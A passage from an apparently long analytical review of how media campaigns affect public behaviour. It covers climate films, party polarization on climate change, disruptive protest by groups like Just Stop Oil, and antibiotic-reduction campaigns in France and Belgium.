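Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart also studied visits to six websites about global warming. Traffic was higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Two research institutes launched their pages around the release date and so missed the first week of increased interest. This suggests that organizations that want to use a film to reach new people should start before it opens.

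Leiserowitz had support for a third survey, four months after the release, but the 2004 article describes only two. Researchers followed the audience of a later British film, *The Age of Stupid*, which depicts a ruined future. *Lights, camera, action* reports that the film raised viewers' concern, motivation and sense that they could make a difference, but that these gains had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Some viewers changed their behavior. But the audience was already unusually concerned and well informed, so the film had little chance to change anyone's mind.

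### An Inconvenient Truth and what viewers did next

Gore's film argues that climate change is real and dangerous, and suggests specific actions only during the credits. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, reports one study of moviegoers and another of students. In both, watching the film increased knowledge, concern and willingness to cut emissions. A before-and-after comparison is fairly reliable over a single evening because little else happens in between, although some viewers may give answers they think the researcher wants. Among the students, willingness right after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

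Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, avoided these self-reports by studying purchases of carbon offsets. An offset is a payment toward a project that reduces emissions, such as a wind farm, to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets sold by Carbonfund, a nonprofit, between March 2006 and March 2008, and a list of the 1,389 ZIP codes where cinemas showed the film. He compared purchases in ZIP codes within 10 miles of a showing with purchases in those farther away, before, during and after the film's run.

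In June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its money, purchases in the nearby ZIP codes rose by about 50% relative to the others, with estimates ranging from 40% to 63% depending on the statistical model. The two groups followed similar trends in the months around the film's run, and the effect was larger within five miles of a showing than between five and ten miles away. Carbonfund did no local paid advertising that could explain the difference. Some other event could explain it only if that event affected the same places in the same two months.

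The increase was weaker and statistically uncertain in the third and fourth months, and close to zero by the fifth. Purchases did not then fall below normal, so buyers had not simply bought early. Most offsets covered one year, but purchases did not rise again in June and July 2007, when people who had bought because of the film would have needed to renew. Carbonfund sent no specific reminder that a year had passed, so some buyers may have forgotten to renew rather than lost interest.

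The 50% increase was tiny in absolute terms, at 182 extra offsets worth about $16,000. Assuming that every other offset seller had the same increase, Jacobsen estimated a national increase of 7,280 offsets, covering 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what 5,500 American households emit in a year. He chose offsets partly because concern about the climate is one of the main reasons people buy them, which made an effect easier to detect. The same film would have changed electricity use or driving by a much smaller percentage.

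Jacobsen also checked whether the film worked only in liberal areas. The estimated effect was larger in more conservative areas, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against a backlash, because people who disliked the film couldn't respond by buying fewer offsets if they had never bought any.

Supporters of the film often cite a bigger change. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who attributed global warming to human activity rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July. The film took about $20 million in those two months. At roughly $6.50 a ticket, that is about 3 million viewers, or 1% of the population. If all of them had been skeptics and the film had convinced them all, the national figure would have risen by 1 point. The rest must have come from news coverage, conversation, unrelated events or differences between the polls. According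 to another column on Big Think, later surveys showed that opinion changed very little in the two years after the film, except that people who were already concerned felt more strongly.

Some effects don't appear in surveys of viewers. The Conversation's *Ten years on* recounts that the founder of Skeptical Science, a website about the evidence for climate change, traces the project to watching Gore's film. If a film inspires a few people to spend years communicating about the climate, their work could matter more than the temporary gains among everyone else. Nobody has a way to measure this influence, and it can't support a claim about the film's average effect.

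### Don't Look Up and an invented comet

*Don't Look Up* never asks its audience to think about carbon dioxide. Two astronomers discover a comet on course to hit Earth, and politicians and television hosts refuse to take them seriously. The comet stands for climate change, although unlike climate change it has a single date of impact and could destroy everything at once. (Films about asteroids as a danger in themselves belong with the evidence on planetary defense.)

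In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 Americans in April and May 2022, about four months after Netflix released the film. They compared viewers with non-viewers on concern about climate change, motivation to act and policy support. They also measured how absorbed viewers felt in the story, which they called "narrative transportation". Viewers who had been deeply absorbed showed stronger climate attitudes.

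This could be because absorbing stories persuade people, or because people who worry about the climate find a satire about ignored scientists more absorbing. A single survey can't show which. People also chose whether to watch the film, which creates the same difficulty as in 2004. Opinion was already changing before the release. The German broadcaster DW cites an American study from September 2021, three months earlier, in which 33% of people were alarmed about the climate, a sharp increase.

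Jacobsen's method would not work here either, because Netflix releases a film everywhere at once, so nobody lives too far away to see it. Researchers could instead send randomly chosen subscribers a recommendation for the film and later survey everyone, including those who ignored it.

### A party divide that opened before Gore's film

Before 1997, Democrats and Republicans differed little in their beliefs about climate change. In the fall of 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Newspapers ran 214 stories about global warming from July to September and 519 in the next three months, while television stories rose from 12 to 224. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, surveyed 688 Americans just before the campaign and 725 just after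 it.

National opinion barely changed. The share who thought the world had probably been warming rose from 77% to 79%, and the share who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious problem fell from 33% to 32%. But the gap between strong supporters of the two parties grew.

| Belief or policy | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
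| Warming will happen in the future | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
| The government should limit air pollution by business | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to reduce pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

All four gaps widened, but Republicans moved away from the administration's position on only two of the questions. On past warming and foreign aid, they stayed put or moved slightly toward it while Democrats moved much further, so opinion polarized without a backlash. The clearest sign of backlash is the 11-point fall in Republicans' belief in future warming. If each survey reached about 100 strong Republicans, that fall has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the consistent widening across the questions is better evidence than the change on any one of them.

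The campaign raised the share of people who considered global warming extremely important to them personally from 9% to 11%, a change that the averages don't show. Krosnick and colleagues put this rise at more than five million people. People in this group were more likely than others to write to officials and give money, so a campaign could increase pressure on politicians without changing most people's views.

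The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change kept growing, from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to Gallup. Overall belief in warming seems to have changed much less. In fall 2025, the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment* (2025) found that 77% of Americans saw solid evidence of warming, the highest share since the survey began in 2008. That matches the 1997 figure, but the questions were different, so the match is partly a coincidence.

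### The case that Democratic publicity repelled Republicans

Merkley and Stecula, who trace Republican skepticism largely to cues from Democrats, set out their case for general readers in the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, published by an environmental think tank. The argument has four steps:

1. Climate change became a bigger story, and politicians took up a growing share of the coverage.
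2. The politicians in that coverage were mostly Democrats, who nearly always supported climate action.
3. Republican voters treated support from the other party's leaders as a reason to doubt the science.
4. The gap between the parties therefore widened.

The strongest evidence is on news content. Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of the Kyoto treaty and in more than half by 2014. At various points, Democrats appeared in more than half of climate stories, while Republicans fell to less than 10%. Between 90% and 100% of Democrats' messages endorsed climate science or policies to limit emissions. Republican messages were mixed, and fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency.

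Gore was the most prominent of these messengers. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of climate reports on network television, almost a fifth of newspaper climate stories and more than half of climate stories on Fox News. Around the time his film came out, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavorably. For those Republicans, his presence was a clear partisan cue, regardless of the scientific evidence in the film.

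The Fox News figure also complicates the argument, because editors at a conservative network decided how often to mention Gore and what to say about him. A Republican who heard about climate change mainly as Gore's cause may have been reacting to Gore's party, to how a trusted network portrayed him, or to both.

Merkley and Stecula tested whether Republicans took Democratic support as a signal. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and found that increases in Democratic cues tended to come before increases in Republican skepticism. They also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more skeptical views.

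The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that such a cue can cause backlash. It doesn't measure how much of the 35-point increase in the gap over 17 years came from this mechanism. The evidence linking the cues to the actual trend comes from the polls and the news data.

### Rival explanations

The best-known alternative explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks manufactured doubt. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued this in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, where they also faulted journalists for false balance. Merkley and Stecula reply that the public rarely heard from these groups. People and organizations that denied climate change appeared in no more than 25% of climate articles between 1984 and 2014, and only 8% of articles resembled false balance or rejected the science. The share of articles that emphasized uncertainty fell from nearly 45%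 in 1997 to about 10% in 2014, as the parties were moving apart.

That is good evidence against false balance in large news outlets as the main cause of the growing divide, but weaker evidence against industry influence in general. Companies and think tanks could persuade Republican politicians, who then persuade voters, without appearing in a newspaper. Merkley and Stecula accept that the doubt campaign may have influenced officeholders. In 1997, opponents of climate action also reached people through paid advertising and talk radio, which a count of news articles leaves out.

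A second possibility is that Republican leaders changed their position on climate change and their voters followed. More than 40% of Republican messages in the news opposed climate science or climate policy during Barack Obama's second term, after the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement. Republicans made up a small share of the politicians in climate stories, but one statement from a leader voters trust may influence them more than several from leaders they dislike.

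Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, supports the view that political leaders influence opinion on climate change. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A general distrust of science would not explain that contrast, but signals from political leaders about climate change could. Attentive conservatives hear from both parties, however, so the contrast doesn't show which party had more influence.

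A more recent case suggests that conservative sources helped widen the party divide. Rode and Ditto, in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, describe research on the Green New Deal, a set of climate policies. Both liberals and conservatives supported it at first. Conservatives then turned against it, especially those who used conservative media, while liberals became more supportive. Prominent Democrats also promoted the plan, so conservatives may also have been reacting against them.

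The sociologist Robert Brulle analyzed what drives American opinion on climate change and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Gore. According to The Conversation, he found that media mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* were associated with greater public urgency, and that polarization fell after the film came out. He attributed the divide mainly to the opposing positions of Democratic and Republican leaders, and thought the results should end the claim that Gore caused it. His findings and Merkley and Stecula's may both be partly right, because a film can raise concern for a year while a much longer series of Democratic statements strengthens the association between climate change and one party.

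The remaining explanation is that, over recent decades, Americans have sorted themselves into parties that match their other views. This can widen the party gap without anyone changing their mind about the climate. Suppose each party has 100 people, and 70 Democrats and 50 Republicans worry about climate change. If 10 worried Republicans and 10 unworried Democrats switch parties, the figures become 80 and 40. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40, although the same 120 people are worried.

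Sorting probably contributed to the long-run trend, because the divide grew on many issues at once. It is a poor explanation for the change in the fall of 1997, because few strong partisans would have switched parties within three months. Pollsters could separate sorting from persuasion by questioning the same people for years, but most of the polls behind the national trends use a new sample each time.

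### Why national trends can't settle the question

Quarterly figures from 2001 to 2014 provide only 56 observations, and yearly figures from 1986 provide 29. Over those years, Democrats talked more about the climate, Republican leaders became more hostile, cable news audiences split and the parties grew apart on nearly everything. When several possible causes rise together, so few observations make it hard to separate their effects, and reasonable choices about which causes to include in a statistical model can change the estimates.

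The order of events is weaker evidence than it may seem that Democratic cues caused Republican skepticism. Suppose Democratic leaders introduce a bill to limit emissions. They appear in the news first because they are promoting it. Business groups and Republican politicians then attack it, and Republican voters turn against it last. Democratic cues would come before Republican skepticism even if Republican voters ignored the Democrats and listened only to their own side.

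People may also dislike the policy itself. Rode and Ditto cite an experiment in which Republicans were less skeptical about climate change after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation. When a Democrat in the news calls for regulation, a Republican may dislike the messenger, the policy or both, but the count of Democratic cues is the same in each case.

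These explanations could all be true. Democratic cues probably explain some of the divide, since they were common in the news and an experiment confirms that they can have this effect. The claim that they mattered more than Republican leaders is much less certain.

### How polarization grows when single messages don't backfire

Message tests rarely find that a climate message backfires among Republicans, and the effects usually differ little between the parties. Rode and Ditto's review includes a few experiments in which statements of scientific consensus seemed to backfire among conservatives, and several others that found no backfire. These results may seem to contradict the 35-point growth in the party gap.

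One reason the party divide can grow is that, outside an experiment, people choose their films and news outlets. Suppose a film raises concern by 4 points among viewers of either party, but 40% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans watch it. Average concern rises by 1.6 points among Democrats and 0.4 among Republicans, so the gap grows by 1.2 points even though the film had the same effect on viewers of both parties.

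Most message tests also present a text about the climate without mentioning a politician or party, whereas much of the news coverage linked the subject to Gore and other Democrats. Merkley and Stecula added party cues and found backlash, so their result does not contradict tests of neutral messages.

Opponents also have no chance to reply in a typical message test, which may end after ten minutes. A large public campaign gives them a reason to respond, as business groups did with their own advertising in 1997. If a campaign persuades 2% of the public but leads the other party's leaders to take a firm stand against it, their opposition could have the larger effect.

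Very small effects could also build up. The gap in worry between the parties grew by about 2 points a year, spread over thousands of stories, speeches and conversations. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect a half-point backlash from one message. Most persuasive effects fade quickly, but a partisan cue may last longer than a fact, because people only need to remember which side supports an idea, and they keep hearing that in the news.

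If so, who delivers a campaign's message can matter even when tests of its text show no harm. Merkley and Stecula recommend using conservatives who accept climate science as messengers, and cite research in which statements from Republican leaders reduced denial among Republicans. They also warn of a trade-off that is harder to avoid. Politicians are drawn to issues that get a lot of attention, and journalists like conflict, so the publicity that makes people notice climate change can also lead them to associate it with one party.

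## Disruptive climate protest as a way into the news

Because journalists like conflict, small groups with little money can get into the news by being disruptive. When activists block a motorway or throw soup at a famous painting, newspapers and broadcasters give them more attention than most charities could afford to buy. But the activists lose control of the message, and many people who hear about them come to dislike them. Researchers disagree about whether this dislike spreads to the cause.

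### What Just Stop Oil got from its protests

Just Stop Oil, a British group that began in 2022, demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members blocked roads, interrupted sporting events and threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* before the group announced an end to disruptive protest in March 2025. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counted the group's mentions in British print media over those three years and found considerably more than for Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, two large environmental organizations. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month.

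Most of this coverage was about the disruption. The Daily Mail mentioned the group more than any other newspaper, and used the term "eco-zealots" in 32% of the articles that did so. Between April 2022 and June 2023, the share of articles that quoted an activist roughly halved, while quotes from annoyed members of the public and affected businesses became much more common. Even the left-leaning Guardian, which stated the group's demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022, did so in only 2 of 34 in June 2023.

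As a result, the group became famous without getting its message across. In a small online survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 7% could say roughly what it wanted. Its name probably didn't help, since it suggests an immediate end to all oil use.

The protests may still have drawn attention to the issue. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a similar rise in articles about the group. But the two main parties were arguing about licences that summer, and that argument would have produced many of these articles anyway.

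Highly disruptive protests with little obvious connection to their goal seem to draw the most media attention, according to research on Just Stop Oil and the animal rights group Animal Rising summarized in Commons Library's *Making a Scene and Making Sense*. Each extra protest in a week was associated with about 20 more donations, so a group can raise money from its supporters even with actions that puzzle the wider public.

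### A hundred articles from the British press

To measure how this coverage affects readers, a team led by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt collected every mainstream British news article it could find about disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025. Vandeweerdt and a co-author explain in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* that they drew 100 of these articles at random, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. The sample therefore reflects what people were likely to read, and Just Stop Oil dominated it.

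The team used AI to shorten long articles and included up to three pictures with each. About 26 people read each article, 2,573 in all, and the team compared their answers with those of 649 people who read nothing. The margins in the table are rough calculations from the sizes of the two groups.

| Outcome | Without an article | Change among readers | Rough 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
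| Named the environment as a top problem for the country | 13% | +13 points | ± 3 |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 points | ± 4 |
| "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 points | ± 4 |
| Concern about climate change, and intentions to act | Not reported | No measurable effect | |

Salience doubled, but people answered just after reading about an environmental protest, so the subject was fresh in their minds. The comparison group read nothing, so an article about a flood might have had the same effect. The experiment measures the effect of the coverage as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the disruption. This may not matter to activists, because without the disruption there would have been no article.

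The gain in policy support is the least certain result. The researchers list it among the effects outside the margin of error, so their analysis was presumably more precise than a simple comparison of percentages. They consider it more important than the fall in environmentalist identity, which was their closest measure of how readers felt about the protesters. When answering the identity question, some readers may have meant only that they were not like the environmentalists in the article. Of the 12 colleagues the researchers asked, six leaned toward policy support as the more important result, one chose identity, and five thought it too uncertain to call.

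The authors call these results preliminary, and no fuller paper seems to have followed. They also left out video and social media, where many people saw the protests. The soup video alone drew almost 50 million views on Twitter.

An earlier, peer-reviewed study by Vandeweerdt found less favorable effects. It used coverage of two protests, a motorway blockade in Denmark and the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), readers were 10 to 19% more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but less likely to support the activists' demands. People who read about the Danish blockade, a protest against new motorways, became more favorable to new motorways. The later study asked about broader policies, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. A protest might therefore help climate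 policy in general while harming the one proposal people associate with it.

### Disliking the messenger and rejecting the cause

The best-known evidence against disruption is *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which describes six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its activists used extreme tactics, meaning actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants considered these actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement and identified with it less. An early version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reports that support for the cause also fell, and that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win the public over.

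Other experiments found that people can dislike protesters without changing their minds about the issue. In Schürmann's *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, blockades and attacks on artworks made people, especially on the left, view climate protesters less favorably, but did not change support for the protesters' policy goals. Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, showed Italians material about protests that targeted artworks. Participants disapproved of the protests, but the material did not meaningfully change their environmental concern, voting intentions or willingness to give up a cash bonus to an environmental organization. With only about 1,000 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

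People's opinion of a tactic also depends on who uses it. Mannoni cites polling from early 2024 in which 22% of Italians supported climate activists, while 77% supported farmers who were blocking roads at the time. Berglund and colleagues found a similar distinction in the Daily Mail, which described people who sawed down traffic cameras in protest at a London vehicle charge as "activists" or "vigilantes" and quoted members of the public who called them heroes.

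But a large French experiment found that extreme protest also harmed the cause. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, some of the 8,001 participants learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a public transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activist group and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions reduced it further. This is the strongest evidence that dislike of protesters can spread to policy.

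Familiarity with the protest group may explain part of the disagreement. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) point out that the experiments with negative results have mostly used fictional groups, so they measure a first reaction. Most British readers already had an opinion of Just Stop Oil, so one more article could change it only a little.

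Real articles also contain things a written scenario usually leaves out, such as hostile adjectives, court sentences and sometimes the activists' reasons. In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) studied Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London and found that reports from different news sources moved support for activism in different directions. But realistic material doesn't guarantee a mild result. Ozden notes in *Why I could be wrong about Soupgate* that participants in one of Feinberg and colleagues' experiments watched news coverage of protests against Donald Trump, and the extreme protests increased support for Trump.

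The studies also make different comparisons. Feinberg and colleagues compared extreme protests with milder ones, while Vandeweerdt's team compared reading about a protest with reading nothing. A peaceful march may persuade its audience better but achieve less because hardly anyone hears about it. Suppose a march raises policy support by 2 points among the 5% of the public who read about it, and a blockade raises it by 1 point among the 50% who read about that. The march raises national support by 0.1 points and the blockade by 0.5. But if the blockade lowers support by 1 point among its readers, national support falls by 0.5 points. The different comparisons can't explain the French result, because that experiment included a control group.

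### The radical flank effect

A disruptive group may help other organizations with the same goals even if it makes itself unpopular. The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's more radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It is positive if the moderates seem more reasonable by contrast, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using descriptions of two climate groups. The first group used either moderate or radical tactics, while the second was always moderate and described in the same way. Support for the second group averaged 73 on a 100-point scale when the first was radical and 69 when it was moderate. In a similar experiment on animal rights, radical tactics by the first group also increased support for the second,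 but a radical agenda made little difference. People read about the two groups one after the other, which the researchers acknowledge may have encouraged them to contrast the groups. The French experiment found no such benefit for a moderate group.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Sustainability*, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. According to an earlier report by Social Change Lab, the research organization that ran the surveys, the pollster YouGov questioned 1,741 people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

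That link is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. A United Nations climate summit took place during the same two weeks, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and the protests. Awareness is also hard to measure, since about 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of an organization the researchers invented. Even if the link is causal, multiplying the average rise in awareness by the estimated effect accounts for only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

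Support for climate policies also rose, but as far as the researchers could tell, awareness of Just Stop Oil was not the cause. Support rose less among people whose awareness rose more, though this could be due to chance. There were weak signs of polarization, with awareness linked to lower policy support among people who had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth and to higher support among those who had more. People did not become more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth or sign its petitions.

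Mayrhofer and colleagues found a clearer political split in Germany. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and studied how coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. In the month after heavy coverage of Last Generation, comments became more favorable to Fridays for Future on left-leaning news sites and less favorable on right-leaning ones. People who write comments are more politically engaged than most readers, so the split among the wider public is probably smaller.

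### How long the effects last

The radical flank effects that Mayrhofer and colleagues found mostly disappeared over longer periods. Vandeweerdt's team surveyed people only once, right after they had read an article, so we don't know whether any effect lasted. The effects of other climate news fade within weeks.

The best evidence for a longer effect is Brehm and Gruhl's *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (2024). They used a German survey conducted throughout the year to compare people interviewed in the two weeks before a protest with people interviewed in the two weeks after. Across 24,535 interviews, the share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after protests. The increase was also statistically significant in the fifth and sixth weeks, though not in the third and fourth. Concern rose by 1.6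 points after civil disobedience and 1.0 after marches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the civil disobedience in that study took place at coal mines and other industrial sites, and only one protest involved blocking roads. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, studied Last Generation's road blockades and paint attacks and found no direct effect on environmental attitudes or support for the Green Party. People may accept disruption more readily when it affects a coal company than when it makes them late for work.

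In Britain, public concern about climate change stayed high and changed little from 2021 to 2025. Opinion moved more on Just Stop Oil's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences. In May 2023, more people supported the ban than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025, supporters were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because Conservative voters moved most and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. But a minister had called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", so the group's unpopularity may have made the government's partisan message more effective.

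### Laws against protest

The clearest political backlash has been against protest itself. British ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter protest laws, and police used the new powers mainly against the group. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. In January 2024, Italy introduced fines of €10,000 to €60,000 for damaging or defacing cultural property, after climate protests at museums and monuments. Climate policy did not face the same backlash. Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, kept its promise to ban new North Sea licences, though nobody can tell whether it would have done so without the protests.

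In February 2022, before Just Stop Oil was well known, 63% of Britons already supported making tactics such as blocking roads a crime, so the group did not create public support for tougher laws. But its unpopularity may have increased support for severe punishment. In 2023, only 29% of people chose prison as the right sentence for nonviolent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road. A year later, a majority approved of the prison sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The two polls covered different cases, so they aren't directly comparable, but people seem more willing to imprison protesters they already dislike than protesters in general.

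## Antibiotic campaigns in France and Belgium

Antibiotic campaigns ask people to change a habit, usually expecting a prescription for a cold, whereas most climate campaigns try to win support for a policy. Health insurers record the antibiotics they pay for, so the results of antibiotic campaigns are easier to measure, and evaluators don't have to rely on surveys.

Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones behind. The survivors multiply and can spread to other people, so resistance becomes more common as a population takes more antibiotics. Resistant infections killed more than 35,000 people in Europe in 2020, according to an estimate in *Antimicrobial consumption in the EU/EEA (ESAC-Net)* (2025), a report by the European Union's public health agency, ECDC. Yet one prescription adds too little resistance to notice, and most of the harm falls on other patients, perhaps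 years later.

Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, which cause colds, flu and most acute bronchitis, so a patient who goes without one for a cold loses nothing. A campaign can therefore ask people to change their habits now without first persuading them to care about the long-term risk of antibiotic resistance.

### The French slogan and the work with doctors

In the early 2000s France used more antibiotics than any other country in Europe. *Significant Reduction of Antibiotic Use in the Community after a Nationwide Campaign* (Sabuncu, David and colleagues, 2009) describes the campaign that the French national health insurance system launched in 2002 with the slogan "Les antibiotiques, c'est pas automatique" ("Antibiotics are not automatic"). The aim was to cut antibiotic use outside hospitals by 25%, mainly by reducing prescriptions to young children with viral infections. The insurer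 repeated the campaign every winter from October to March, when infections and prescriptions peak.

The slogan gave people a short line to remember at the doctor's office and didn't mention resistance. Pierre Fayn, a village doctor in south-eastern France, recalled explaining to parents why a cold needed no antibiotic and hearing their child chant the slogan back.

Television advertising was only one part of the program. A presentation published by the French health ministry reports more than 500 press items a year from 2002 to 2005. It also describes a 20-page brochure for 60,000 general practitioners, 7,000 pediatricians and 3,000 ear, nose and throat specialists. *Antibiotics Are Not Automatic Anymore* (Huttner and Harbarth, 2009) reports that many family doctors also had one-to-one educational sessions. The program promoted treatment guidelines and a rapid test for streptococcus, a bacterium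 that causes some sore throats. A doctor with a negative test result can refuse a prescription with more confidence.

### How researchers arrived at a 26.5% fall

Sabuncu and colleagues, some of whom worked for the insurer that ran the campaign, analyzed 453 million prescriptions from July 2000 to March 2007. They modeled weekly prescriptions before the campaign, including the seasonal rise and fall and how each week's figure depended on earlier weeks. They then extended the model over the next five winters, allowing the average level to change each winter, and compared that level with the one expected without a campaign.

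By the winter of 2006–07, prescriptions were 27.0% below the expected level. A mild flu season could reduce prescriptions without any change in habits, so the researchers adjusted for weekly reports of flu-like illness and found a fall of 26.5%, with an uncertainty range of 19.6% to 33.5%. After the campaigns began, a given rise in flu-like illness brought 45% fewer extra prescriptions than before, as one would expect if doctors had become less likely to treat viral infections with antibiotics.

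The 26.5% fall is a model estimate for winter prescriptions. The recorded winter rate fell from 72.4 to 56.6 prescriptions per 100 people, or 21.9%. By 2005–06, full-year prescriptions had fallen 17.3% and winter prescriptions 23.8%. The insurer's target was a 25% cut in total use, so the researchers' conclusion that France reached it in five years holds only for the modelled winter figure.

The model also assumes that, without the campaign, prescriptions would have stayed near their level of the previous two winters. Two winters are a short baseline, but earlier research that Sabuncu and colleagues cite found no significant decrease in French antibiotic use from 1992 to 2000. A large fall just after that would have been surprising without a specific cause.

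The table gives the estimated change from the pre-campaign level in each age group, before any adjustment for flu.

| Age | Winter 2002–03 | Winter 2004–05 | Winter 2006–07 | 95% range for 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | −1.2% | −14.9% | −30.1% | −40.7% to −19.6% |
| 6 to 15 | −5.2% | −26.1% | −35.8% | −48.3% to −23.2% |
| Over 15 | −12.5% | −13.4% | −20.5% | −25.6% to −15.4% |

The timing of the declines fits poorly with a campaign aimed mainly at young children, whose prescriptions barely changed for two winters while those of adults fell immediately. Sabuncu and colleagues suggest that it may take several campaigns to overcome the reluctance of parents and doctors. Of the three age groups, 6- to 15-year-olds had the largest fall, which the researchers attribute partly to doctors' use of the throat test, which advertising cannot replace.

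Contrary to the trend, prescriptions of one group of antibiotics, quinolones, rose by 12.8%. Huttner and Harbarth note that some patients may therefore have received a less suitable antibiotic than before. The researchers also did not examine whether fewer prescriptions led to more complications, such as pneumonia after a chest infection.

### Belgium: far fewer packages, slightly fewer doses

Belgium started its campaign two years before France. *The First European Antibiotic Awareness Day* (Coenen, Costers and colleagues, 2008) describes prime-time television spots, posters and booklets that ran for three winters from December 2000. One slogan, "Save antibiotics, they may save your life", referred to the future danger. In 2004 the campaign changed to a more practical message, that antibiotics don't work for colds, acute bronchitis or flu.

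After the first winter, 46% of the public remembered the campaign, mostly from television, and fewer people expected an antibiotic for a cold, flu or a sore throat. Antibiotic sales that winter, adjusted for flu, were 6.5% lower than in 1999–2000. In the second winter they were only 3.4% lower than in 1999–2000, a difference that could be due to chance.

The size of the long-run decline depends on how use is measured. Between the winters of 1999–2000 and 2017–18, outpatient antibiotic use fell by 42.8% in packages but by only 12.8% in defined daily doses, the standard quantity of each drug for a day of adult treatment. The average package must therefore have held about 52% more doses by the end of the period.

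Researchers who favor counting packages treat them as a proxy for courses of treatment, which the campaign asked people to avoid. Tulkens (2019) objects in *Do Public Campaigns And Changes In Antibiotic Pricing Affect Antibiotic Consumption* that counting packages instead of absolute quantities is one of several "manipulations of the metrics" behind claims of success. Measured in doses, Belgian use dipped briefly after the early campaigns and then stayed largely constant.

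Either side could be right. Suppose 100 patients used to need two small packages each and now need one large one. The number of packages halves, although the same people take the same amount. But if doctors treat 70 patients instead of 100 and give each of them 14 doses instead of 10, the total falls only from 1,000 doses to 980, although 30 people have avoided an antibiotic. Doses per patient did rise in some cases, since the recommended dosage of one widely used antibiotic went up. Counting the people treated each year would settle the matter better than counting packages or doses.

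The estimated savings are even less certain. The review *Antimicrobial resistance* puts spending on six Belgian campaigns between 2002 and 2009 at €2.4 million and savings at €90 million. It reports about €25 saved per euro spent, although those totals would give about €37. For the first two campaigns, an estimate based on the falls of 6.5% and 3.4% gave only about €5.50 per euro. The lower limit of the estimated savings from the second campaign was €56,000, while the campaign cost €385,000.

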